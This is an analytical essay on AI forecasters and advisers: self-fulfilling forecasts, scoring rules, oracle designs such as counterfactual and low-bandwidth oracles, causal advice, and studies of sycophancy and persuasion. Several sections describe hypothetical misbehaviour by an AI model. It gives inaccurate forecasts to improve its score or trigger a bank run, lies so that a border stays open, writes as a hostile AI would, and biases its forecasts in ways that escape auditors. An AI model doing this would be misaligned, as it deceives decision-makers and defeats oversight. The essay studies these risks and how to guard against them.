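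*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that an algorithm can always efficiently find forecasts that pass strict calibration tests, even when the forecasts influence the events they predict. It also warns that such forecasts aren't always desirable. A good calibration record therefore doesn't show that a forecaster is harmless once people act on its forecasts.

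### What scoring rules reward

A predictor that seeks the best score may not even give an accurate forecast. In the recession example, the honest forecast is 20%, with an expected Brier score of 0.160. A forecast of 10% would lower the true chance to 18% and get an expected score of

(0.10 − 0.18)² + 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.154.

The predictor does better by understating the risk of a recession. This makes the forecast somewhat less accurate, but it also pushes the actual probability of a recession further from 50%, where events are hardest to predict.

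In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that changing the scoring rule doesn't remove this problem. Under every strictly proper rule, some other forecast can score better than the fixed point, even when the forecast's influence is mild and there is only one fixed point. If influence varies smoothly, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest unless it is 0 or 100%. The bank in the first example is an exception because its depositors react only at the 30% mark. Shading the forecast from 98% to 99% wouldn't affect the outcome, so the predictor has no reason to do it.

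Oesterheld and colleagues give their own example of a bank run, in which the chance of a run varies smoothly with the forecast and the fixed points are at 10%, 60% and 90%. Their formula implies that a forecast of 100% gets the best Brier score, although the chance of a run is then about 95%. A forecaster seeking the best score would therefore give an inaccurate forecast and also cause the run.

They also show how large the error can get. Let L be the most that the true chance can move for each point of change in the forecast. Under the Brier score, for an event that either happens or doesn't, the best-scoring forecast p satisfies

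|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − ½|.

In the recession example, L is 0.2 and p is 0.1, so the limit is 0.08, which is exactly the gap between the forecast of 10% and the true chance of 18%. If L were 0.01, the gap could never exceed half a percentage point. A tournament bot with few readers can therefore gain almost nothing by distorting its forecast, but a forecaster that markets and governments follow closely can gain a lot. The limit covers only inaccuracy, so it doesn't prevent a predictor from choosing the worse of two accurate forecasts.

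For yes-or-no questions, a suitable scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but it has to reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. An AI system trained this way might forecast badly wherever accuracy earned little reward. If there were several fixed points, the rule would still favor either the highest or the lowest. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

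They also simulated 948 random situations, each with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, and errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. The simulations used simple linear models of influence, so the figures are only a first indication of what would happen in a real market.

Chan (2022) is a little more hopeful in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. In his model, too, proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, but he adds audits and finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive. Whether these rules would work outside his model depends on how closely real influence resembles the kind he assumed.

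### Would training produce a score-seeker?

All of these results concern a predictor that considers the effects of its forecasts and picks the forecast with the best expected score. Training might not produce such a predictor. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about whether a machine that learns to predict anything would start making self-fulfilling prophecies. The engineer in the story thinks the worry is confused. In the engineer's view, the machine's answer is just its prediction of what people will observe, so there is no separate step in which it could choose an answer for its effects.

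The engineer's reply is right about only some kinds of training. Suppose a developer publishes forecasts for 20 banks like the first one, giving ten a 10% chance of failure and ten a 98% chance. The average penalty will be about 0.09 for the first group and 0.02 for the second. If the developer reinforces whichever kind of forecast scored better, training will push the predictor toward 98%, and so toward more bank failures. But the developer could instead treat each outcome as fixed and ask how the forecast for that bank should have differed. On average, the forecasts in both groups would then stay where they were.

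Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of the second kind lead to fixed points without favoring any particular one. They also find that prices in prediction markets end up close to a fixed point if each trader is small. This supports the engineer, as long as developers use only such methods.

Today's machine forecasters mostly train on questions that have already resolved, and this training can't reward them for influencing events. The risk that they will learn to do so grows if companies begin choosing between versions of a forecaster by the accuracy of its published forecasts, a practice that is incompatible with consequence-invariant training. Many forecasters are also general models that have already learned to pursue high scores on other tasks. Such a model might do the same with its forecasts when it recognizes that people will act on them.

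A predictor might not need to recognize its own influence to make self-fulfilling prophecies. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) considered a machine that models a device called the Predict-O-Matic as it would any other object in the world. His follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, argues that a belief in extremely accurate predictors could be enough. For example, a predictor might learn that a newspaper's forecasts nearly always come true. If it expects the newspaper to print a high chance that a bank will fail, it will give a high chance itself. If the newspaper then prints that answer, a bank run follows and seems to confirm that the newspaper is accurate.

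We can't work out from the mathematics how often a trained language model would do any of this, but researchers could test it with small simulated banks. They could train one copy of a model on fixed records and another on the scores of its published forecasts, then compare how many banks fail. Bengio and colleagues suggest building toy situations of this kind, but they would add the results to the training data so that the predictor learns how forecasts affect events.

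### Predicting what a hostile AI would write

A text predictor can be dangerous even if it never tries to influence anything. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues consider a language model that only predicts how documents continue. A user who wants the solution to a hard research problem could write the opening of a paper dated ten years from now and let the model predict the rest.

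By then, an AI system might be writing such papers. If the model predicts that a hostile AI wrote this one, its most accurate continuation is what that AI would have written, including any hidden flaw or attempt to manipulate the reader.

Harder problems make this more likely. Suppose hostile AIs write 5% of the documents that fit the user's opening. Half of these AIs can produce a convincing solution, but only one human team in 1,000 can. (These figures are invented too.) The probability that a convincing solution comes from a hostile AI is then

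(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.96.

The user can reduce the risk by asking for something that people could plausibly have written, or by giving the document an earlier date. But the model then gives roughly what people could have produced without it, though perhaps much faster.

LawZero's predictor should be less exposed because users would ask it whether a claim is true rather than what a document would contain. It could still overweight the hypothesis that a hidden malicious agent accounts for its data. Bengio and colleagues say their safety bound covers predictors with this fault, so the protection depends on how good that bound is.

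### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

One way to stop a predictor from raising its score by influencing events is to score only the answers that nobody reads beforehand. *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, proposes this design and calls it a "counterfactual oracle". A random device decides whether people will read each answer. In perhaps one case in 100, a machine locks the answer away until the event has resolved. The oracle is scored only on these answers, and people read the other 99. Since the oracle can't tell which kind of case it is in, its best policy is always to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

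In the first bank example, if depositors stay calm when they see no forecast, the oracle gives 10%. The newspaper prints this in most cases, and the bank is no worse off. But suppose a weaker bank has a 35% chance of failing when nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle gives 35%, the newspaper prints it, depositors panic, and the chance of failure rises to 98%, even though the oracle had no incentive to make the bank fail.

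The forecasts can also be wrong once people act on them. A health minister who reads that a large outbreak is 80% likely may close the border and lower the chance to 30%. The forecast was useful as a warning, but she still doesn't know how likely the outbreak is after her decision.

Training is slow as well. Mantic used about 10,000 questions to train its forecaster. If only one answer in 100 were locked and scored, a developer would have to ask a million questions to get as many scores. People would also have to leave the locked answers unread, even in an emergency. Hiding one answer also achieves little if copies of the same model give similar forecasts to a thousand other customers. Training on old questions avoids most of these problems.

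In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested an easier version, in which the predictor would make its forecast for an imagined world where it doesn't exist, or exists but has no effect on anything else. Nobody would have to lock answers away, but people would have to trust the predictor's account of a world they can't observe. A published forecast could still start a panic, so the researchers would add a guardrail to withhold forecasts that might, for example, sway an election.

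### Short lists and rival predictors

Armstrong and O'Rorke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people wrote and consider safe. A choice among three options carries about 1.6 bits of information, and a probability in whole percentages carries about 6.7. An oracle can't fit a detailed plan or a persuasive speech into so few bits.

Restricting an oracle to a prewritten list of answers is a sensible precaution in case it is hostile, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. Even if the oracle can only say that a bank is "likely to fail" or "unlikely to fail", the first answer can start a bank run. The people who write the list also have to think of every useful answer beforehand, so the oracle can't suggest a treatment or policy that nobody had considered. And if the same oracle answers thousands of questions, its short answers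 can add up to a long message.

Another proposal, which Rubi Hudson, one of Oesterheld's co-authors, has worked on, uses scoring rules that give each of two competing predictors its own score minus the other's. A predictor then gains no advantage by making the world more predictable, because that raises both scores equally.

This works well for some decisions, but in others it rewards a false forecast. Suppose a large outbreak has a 50% chance if the minister closes the border and a 90% chance if she leaves it open. A single predictor gets a better expected Brier score if the border stays open (0.09 instead of 0.25), because the outcome is more certain. It could falsely claim that closing the border leaves a 95% chance of an outbreak, so that she sees no reason to close it. The border would then stay open, and nobody would ever test the claim. Oesterheld and colleagues cite 2010 work by Abraham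 Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that identified this incentive.

Suppose the minister also consults a rival predictor that is honest. If the lie persuades her to leave the border open, both predictors get the same score and the dishonest one gains nothing. If she closes the border, the honest predictor wins. An earlier proposal had the decision-maker choose partly at random, so that every forecast had some chance of being tested, but few ministers would let chance help decide whether to close a border.

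Competition between predictors fails in the bank example. Suppose the newspaper publishes the average of two forecasts, and both predictors start at the honest 10%. If one switches to 98%, the average rises to 54% and starts a run. The switcher's expected penalty is then about 0.02, while its rival's is 0.79. Competition therefore gives each predictor a new reason to ruin the bank, because doing so makes its rival score much worse. The method is promising when forecasts affect events only through someone's choice among a few options, each with its own forecast, but it is unsafe when the published number itself changes the outcome.

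### Treating publication as an action

LawZero separates predicting from publishing. Its predictor has to answer questions of the form "If we published the number q, how likely would the event be?" The condition is written do(published answer = q), where "do" means that somebody sets the value rather than observing it. Seeing a newspaper print a high probability that a bank will fail could be evidence of bad loans, because the newspaper may have learned about them, but choosing to print that number is not. Under LawZero's rules, the choice can change the predictor's view of what depositors will do next, but not of anything that happened earlier.

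Ordinary program code then looks for values of q that satisfy

q = Q(event | context, do(published answer = q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. In the first bank example, the code could try every whole percentage from 0 to 100. The predictor would answer 10% for each number below 30 and 98% for the rest, so the code would find the two fixed points. It would then choose between them by a written rule that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues give the example of preferring the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm. If the designers have listed a bank failure as a harm, the code publishes 10%, and most such banks survive.

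This is better than leaving the choice to the score. Each "if we published" question has a single correct answer, so the predictor never has to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts, and consequence-invariant training gives it no reason to favor either number. If no fixed point exists, the code can publish the number that comes closest. For Bob, that would be about 50%, even though the predictor could predict his response to that number almost with certainty, so withholding the forecast seems more honest.

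The choice between fixed points relies on estimates that are hard to check. The newspaper publishes only one number, so nobody finds out what would have happened if it had published the other. If depositors panic at 8% instead of 30%, a forecast of 10% will cause the run that the code was meant to prevent. Machine forecasters have also done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and how a crowd will react to a number it has never seen is a conditional question.

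### Someone has to choose the prophecy

A choice made by readable code can still be a bad one. A rule to publish the most confident fixed point would be just as easy to read and audit, and it would bring down the bank. Auditors can confirm that the code follows its rule, but somebody still has to decide which future the rule should favor.

Nearly everyone would agree on which forecast is less harmful for a healthy bank, but an election is harder. Suppose that voters like to back a winner, and that a forecast giving a candidate either 40% or 60% of the vote would come true if published. Choosing the less harmful forecast then means deciding which candidate would do less harm, and predictive accuracy can't make that decision neutral. Whoever writes the rule for choosing between accurate forecasts could therefore decide the election.

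Bengio and colleagues leave it to designers to define harm, which they call a very difficult question. They argue that the definition needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system, not the predictor's training. This defense is fair when the guardrail blocks an obviously dangerous answer, but it is weaker here, because the same definition may determine which of two outcomes occurs when different people want different ones.

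Withholding the forecast avoids some of these choices, but silence can influence people too. If a newspaper publishes a forecast for every bank except one, depositors at that bank will suspect the missing forecast was bad. Publishing both conditional forecasts, "10% if people stay calm and 98% if they don't", would be more candid, but readers might well withdraw their money once they see how much depends on what other depositors do.

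A rule made in advance for a whole class of questions would be safer than withholding forecasts case by case. A newspaper could decide never to publish forecasts about individual banks, and election forecasters could agree to stop a few weeks before the vote. Readers could then infer nothing about a particular bank or candidate from the lack of a forecast. The public would lose some of the forecasts it most wants, and a bank regulator that still received forecasts privately would have to decide what to do with them.

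## Do better forecasts and advice lead to better and safer decisions?

A bank regulator who gets a forecast in private can act on it without starting a panic. But a more accurate forecast helps only if it improves her decision, which depends partly on how much more accurate forecasts can still become.

### How much accuracy is left to gain

On some subjects, very simple methods capture most of what anyone can predict. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting markets with basic statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. The football model used only how often home teams win and the two teams' recent results. The market's prediction of the final point difference was typically off by 13.3 points and the model's by 13.7, which is 3% worse. A model that didn't use any information about which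 teams were playing was off by 14.5. The film model used only the number of screens a film would open on and how often people had searched for it online, and its error was 6% larger than the market's.

Goel and colleagues doubted that differences of a few percent in forecast accuracy would matter in politics, policy or business. A gambler who bets on thousands of games can make a lot of money from a small advantage, but a government seldom faces the same decision twice. The forecast is also only one part of the decision, and the other parts have their own errors.

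Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues try hard to be unpredictable. They use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a game whose winner was certain. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this by looking separately at games between a winning team and a losing one, where the markets' advantage was still small. Alexander isn't convinced, because world events look quite different. The sports markets' Brier score was only about 0.04 better than answering 50% every time, while that of Metaculus's professionals was 0.13 better. This shows that world events are easier to predict than football games, but it doesn't show how much predictable information the professionals have missed.

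To estimate how well AI could forecast, Alexander uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, a professional forecaster about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He then supposes that the best possible AI will beat the best people by a margin similar to some earlier improvement. If that margin matches the gain of markets over simple models, the limit for AI is 56. If it matches the lead of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters, the limit is 65. An analogy with chess programs, which have kept improving since they first beat the world champion, gives 85.

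Alexander estimates that when a prediction market is at 50% on an event that will happen, these three AI systems would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%.

These estimates are very rough. Alexander calls the arithmetic napkin math and admits that he relied on AI for some of it. He guessed several points on the scale, and Samotsvety's rating comes from its own publicity. Nobody knows how to convert an advantage in chess into an advantage in forecasting. Alexander is only about 70% confident that AI will go far beyond the best people.

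Even the lowest estimate is better than it sounds, because 54% is an average. A forecaster can't know beforehand which events will happen, so it sometimes moves away from 50% in the wrong direction. Suppose it sorts the market's 50% questions into two equal groups and correctly gives one group 64% and the other 36%. Its average forecast for the events that do happen is then

0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.54.

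So a four-point average gain can come from moving every forecast by 14 points. For the highest estimate, 62%, the groups would have to be at roughly 75% and 25%.

A move of that size matters only if the decision was close. If precautions cost $60 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, they are worth taking when the chance of the loss is above 60%. A regulator who believes the chance is 50% does nothing. A forecast of 64% leads her to take the precautions, which saves an average of $4 million. If the precautions cost $70 million, the better forecast is worth nothing to her, because she would not take them at 36%, 50% or 64%.

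Alexander thinks all these gains are small compared with what governments could get by listening to forecasters in the first place. That seems right, but it makes the case for AI forecasting depend less on accuracy and more on whether officials can use the forecasts.

### Why a forecast is not yet advice

Return to the health minister who has to decide whether to close the border. Suppose that half of all outbreaks are severe and half are mild, and that the past record looks like this:

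| Outbreak | How often governments close the border | Chance of wide spread if closed | Chance of wide spread if open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Mild | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Closing the border helps in both kinds of outbreak. But the minister doesn't know which kind she is facing, so she asks a machine forecaster how likely wide spread is if the border closes, and how likely it is if the border stays open. Nine out of ten closures happen in severe outbreaks, so the correct answer to the first question is

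0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%.

Most countries that keep their borders open have mild outbreaks, so the answer to the second is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%.

The forecast risk is 55% if the border is closed and 26% if it stays open, so it looks as if closing the border would roughly double the risk. Both forecasts are accurate, and a forecaster that gave them for many outbreaks would be perfectly calibrated. More training on the Brier score wouldn't help, because these forecasts already score best.

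The minister needs to know what her own choice would change. Closing the border doesn't make an outbreak severe, so the chance of a severe one is 50% whatever she does. If she closes the border, the chance of wide spread is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%,

and if she leaves it open, the chance is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%.

Closure therefore cuts the risk by 15 percentage points. These are the causal figures, and an adviser has to find them.

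The two pairs of numbers differ because the governments in the record had information about severity that the forecaster lacked, so the forecaster treated their decisions as evidence of how severe the outbreak was. If its input included the fact that this outbreak was severe, it would give 60% and 80%, and the problem would disappear. One partial remedy is to give the forecaster everything the minister knows, which is easier inside a ministry than on a public prediction market. This fails if her decision also reflects something that nobody wrote down, such as a chief medical officer's hunch.

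An adviser could also estimate the whole table and do the second calculation itself. But governments rarely close borders in mild outbreaks or leave them open in severe ones, so the record contains few examples of either. The adviser would have to fill these gaps with models of how disease spreads, and its advice would be only as good as those models.

Even with the right causal figures, decision-makers still have to judge whether a 15-point reduction is worth stranding thousands of people. De Neufville adds that they struggle to use the probability of a single outcome. They need to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it less likely, and they need to compare many alternatives. Asking a group of human forecasters about every alternative usually costs too much and takes too long. If each machine forecast costs $8, like the one about colds, a ministry could compare eight policies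 under five scenarios for $320.

### People who forecast with AI

In one small experiment, most people who could consult an AI model forecast less accurately than the AI did on its own, even though they could have matched it by copying its answers. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 77 people in Berkeley forecast questions that were open on Polymarket at the time. The 35 people without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147 (lower is better), and the four AI models scored 0.055 on their own. The 42 people who could consult one of these models averaged about 0.136, calculated from Ming's results, which is only slightly better than the people without AI and much worse than the AI.

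Ming sorted these 42 people by how they had used the model. The 24 who mostly adopted its answer scored 0.104. Nine used it to check a guess they had already made, and they scored 0.317, worse than answering 50% to everything. Another nine argued back and forth with it and scored 0.038, close to the market's 0.035. These nine also did better on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's points of view.

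The groups of nine are tiny, and Ming didn't assign anyone to a way of working, so the best forecasters may have been people who would do well with any tool. But the poor result for people who checked a prior guess is worrying, because a busy official would probably use a forecaster that way.

Ming also tried a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. With this model, 30% of users reached the successful style instead of 21%, but users rated their satisfaction at only 1 or 2 out of 10. A company that sold such a product would soon face competition from one whose product gave answers.

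Other results are more encouraging. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident. The study couldn't show why. People may have thought harder because they could discuss the question with the assistant, in which case the quality of the AI's forecasts mattered less than it seems.

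AI advice can also make every person in a group more accurate and still make the group's average less accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research that found this effect. A crowd's average is accurate only if its members make different mistakes. If 100 people each have a typical error of 20 percentage points, and their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is only 2 points. If they all consult the same AI, each person's error might fall to 12 points, but 10 of those points would come from a mistake in the AI's answer that they now share. Averaging can't remove a shared mistake, so the average's error would rise to about 10 points. A cabinet whose members all consult the same model before a meeting has this problem. It could ask them to write down their own estimates first, or give them different models.

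There is much less evidence about what happens when governments and companies act on AI forecasts. Researchers have studied AI sales forecasts in a bakery and in larger retail businesses, but a health minister may never find out whether a forecast was right, as a baker does the next evening. One of Alexander's reviewers, who had a little inside information, suggested that AI companies already make strategic decisions on the advice of models they haven't released. This is hearsay, but I wouldn't be surprised if it were true, and those decisions may matter more than most that governments make with AI.

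### Following and flattering

People are quite willing to take advice from AI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had asked for personal advice said they had followed it. More than 60% followed high-stakes advice, about the same rate as for trivial advice.

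The advice brought no lasting improvement in well-being, which after those two to three weeks was no different from that of the people who had talked about hobbies. Only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter caught those. The 75.6% figure probably overstates how much people rely on AI, because 59.5% of the control group also reported following its advice. Still, people's readiness to follow advice was a poor guide to whether it would help them.

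Medical advice can do more direct harm. In a randomized trial, nearly 1,300 people tried to work out what was wrong with a patient in a written scenario and what to do about it. Rebecca Payne, the study's lead doctor, warned in comments published by the University of Oxford that language models can give wrong diagnoses and fail to recognize when someone needs urgent help.

Another worry is that AI will tell people what they want to hear, which could turn a minister's first instinct into a firm belief. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investing, sharing money and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, some discussed the decision with an AI, and then everyone made a final choice.

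The AI flattered participants, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning. Yet the conversations moved people away from their leanings, and the gap between those who had started on opposite sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a right answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to lift an average participant above 55% of those who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the AI to push people further apart.

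This is probably because even a flattering adviser mentions facts people had overlooked. When the researchers made the AI more flattering, much of the benefit disappeared, but participants still ended up no more polarized than those without AI. Participants also didn't enjoy the extra flattery, which suggests companies have little reason to add more.

Personal conflicts may be different. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants described a dispute from their own lives to an AI. Those who talked to a version instructed to treat their behavior as reasonable and justified were less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a less flattering version. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the experiment doesn't show how either group would compare with people who didn't use an AI.

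On this evidence, ordinary flattery is less dangerous than many experts feared. But participants in these decision tasks had little at stake and no staff who wanted to please them. A president could get far more one-sided advice than they did if he chose an AI system because it agreed with him and had his aides write the questions.

### Persuasion

AI systems can change users' opinions as well as flatter them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. The debaters shifted people's views on British policies by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give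 any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser increased it by about 7 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They wrote about 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made an AI system write short messages at human speed, its advantage over the best debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

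When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. This is reassuring about elections that are months away, but not about decisions made right after the conversation, such as a minister signing an order.

The AI systems in these experiments had instructions to persuade, which an honest adviser would not have. But a developer could secretly give an adviser such instructions, or ordinary training could teach it that persuasive answers get better ratings. One safeguard would be to limit an adviser to the length and pace of a human briefing, a milder restriction than allowing an oracle only to choose from a short list. The drawback is that people also felt they learned less from the slower AI.

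An adviser could also influence decisions by slightly biasing its forecasts, without having to persuade anyone. Suppose a minister will close the border if the chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. The true chance is 49%, but the adviser reports 52%. This worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0009, but it changes her decision. If the adviser consistently added three points, an auditor would need more than 1,000 resolved questions to distinguish the bias from luck. If it did so only on the few questions its developer cared about, the record would probably never reveal it. Good scores are therefore weak protection against a bias that appears only when a decision is close. Auditors would need other tests, such as asking matched questions that differ only in the developer's interest.

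Forethought's essay on AI and epistemics proposes several rules. Developers would publish how their systems decide what to say. The law would forbid anyone from paying a developer to make its AI more favorable to them, and would forbid AI from systematically telling different audiences contradictory things. The ban on payments seems sensible, but it wouldn't stop a developer from making its AI favor the developer's own products.

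Finnveden also suggests measuring how much better a system is at persuading people of true things than of anything at all. He cites an earlier test in which models had a clear advantage when arguing for the truth. The results from Hackenburg and colleagues are less encouraging, though they mostly concern policy opinions, where the conclusion is neither true nor false. An adviser that became more persuasive only when it was right would be very valuable, and developers could at least use this measure to tell whether they were getting closer to one.

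### Who else can use a good forecaster

Accurate forecasts also help people with bad aims. An extortionist could use a forecast to pick a hospital that is likely to pay a ransom. A trader who learns that a bank is in trouble can sell his shares in it to someone who hasn't heard. An AI system with goals of its own could predict which of its actions people would notice.

Some of these users need less accuracy than a responsible government does. Suppose that 1,000 of a city's one million residents would organize protests, and that the police can detain 2,000 people. If the police chose people at random, they would catch about two organizers. If they used a list of predicted organizers on which nine out of ten names were wrong, they would catch 200. A government that cared about the 1,800 people wrongly detained could never use such a list, but an autocrat might use it willingly.

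Gooen expects some damage of this kind, but guesses that the benefits to better governments will outweigh it. He sees no reason yet to think that forecasting will greatly change who holds power. He also worries about companies that can predict their customers better than the customers themselves can, and thinks governments should prevent abuse of this ability.

He thinks AI companies are unlikely to use forecasting only to build AI faster, because they would have to become wiser about building AI without becoming wiser about its dangers to themselves, and everyone able to stop them would have to stay ignorant. But a company can fully understand a danger and still accept it when most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $5 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $50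 billion. If the developer can lose no more than its own value of $200 billion, its expected loss is only $2 billion, so it releases the model. A more accurate forecast would not change that choice. Only a law or a liability rule could make the developer take the rest of the expected cost into account.

Better forecasting may even encourage people to take more risks. Gooen expects it to lead to more experiments, because people could abandon bad projects early and would be more willing to try unusual ones. This would be good for most inventions, but less so where a single failed experiment could harm everyone.

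His safeguard against misuse is to ask the forecasting tools whether to keep improving them. In principle, this should work better as the tools improve. But the question is about how a choice affects rare events over many years, which combines nearly everything that machine forecasters do worst. Several companies also sell forecasts, so if one stopped improving its tools because the answer was no, the others could continue.

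Access to forecasts matters as well as their accuracy. If the strongest forecasters are unreleased models inside AI companies, those companies will foresee events before the officials meant to regulate them. Forethought's essay argues that companies, governments and opposition parties should get powerful advice at about the same time, so that each can check how the others use it. Suppliers would still have power under equal access. Hackenburg and colleagues note that whoever controls a persuasive AI can decide which positions it will argue for, even if every campaign can buy it. They add that cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with rich rivals.

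Wide access makes misuse easier. Providers could reduce misuse while keeping access wide by restricting only the riskier questions. Anyone could ask what a new tax would do to rents, while users would need a good reason to ask about a named person's movements or a particular hospital's weaknesses. Providers could enforce this reasonably well on commercial services, but nobody could enforce it on a model that people run on their own computers.

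### Is forecasting a waste of effort?

Some critics argue that people worried about AI should solve the problem instead of predicting it. In 2022 they objected when the Future Fund, a charitable funder, offered a prize of up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its estimates of when general AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. They argued that someone could forecast everything about AI perfectly and do nothing to make it safer, that building solutions teaches people more about the future than forecasting teaches them about solutions, and that a large prize would draw talented people away from more useful work.

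Forecasts can help researchers choose what to work on, but the critics doubted that this was worth much, because whether a safety method will work usually matters more than exactly when someone will need it. They also cited Amdahl's law to argue that better forecasting would speed up the work only a little, since forecasting is a small part of it.

Moving some safety researchers into forecasting can increase the amount of useful research if the forecasts lead enough of the others to the right method. As a rough example, suppose 100 researchers are split evenly between two methods, only one of which will work, so 50 of them are doing useful research. If five of the 100 switch to forecasting which method will succeed, at least 53% of the remaining 95 must end up on the right method to increase the number doing useful research. Raising the share from 50% to 70% would increase that number to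 about 66, but raising it only to 51% would reduce the number to about 48.

Forecasting can easily be worth the effort, but mostly only when people are unsure what to do and willing to change course. Its defenders replied that forecasting builds a better picture of the world, which can show whether AI safety should be a priority at all. The prize was meant to inform that kind of choice, since a funder that came to see AI as much more dangerous might have moved most of its money.

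Machine forecasts weaken the objection further, because researchers no longer have to spend weeks producing an estimate themselves. The objection still applies to the people who build the forecasters, many of whom could be working on AI safety directly. Their work is easiest to justify when a particular ministry, company or funder has already said which decision a forecast could change.
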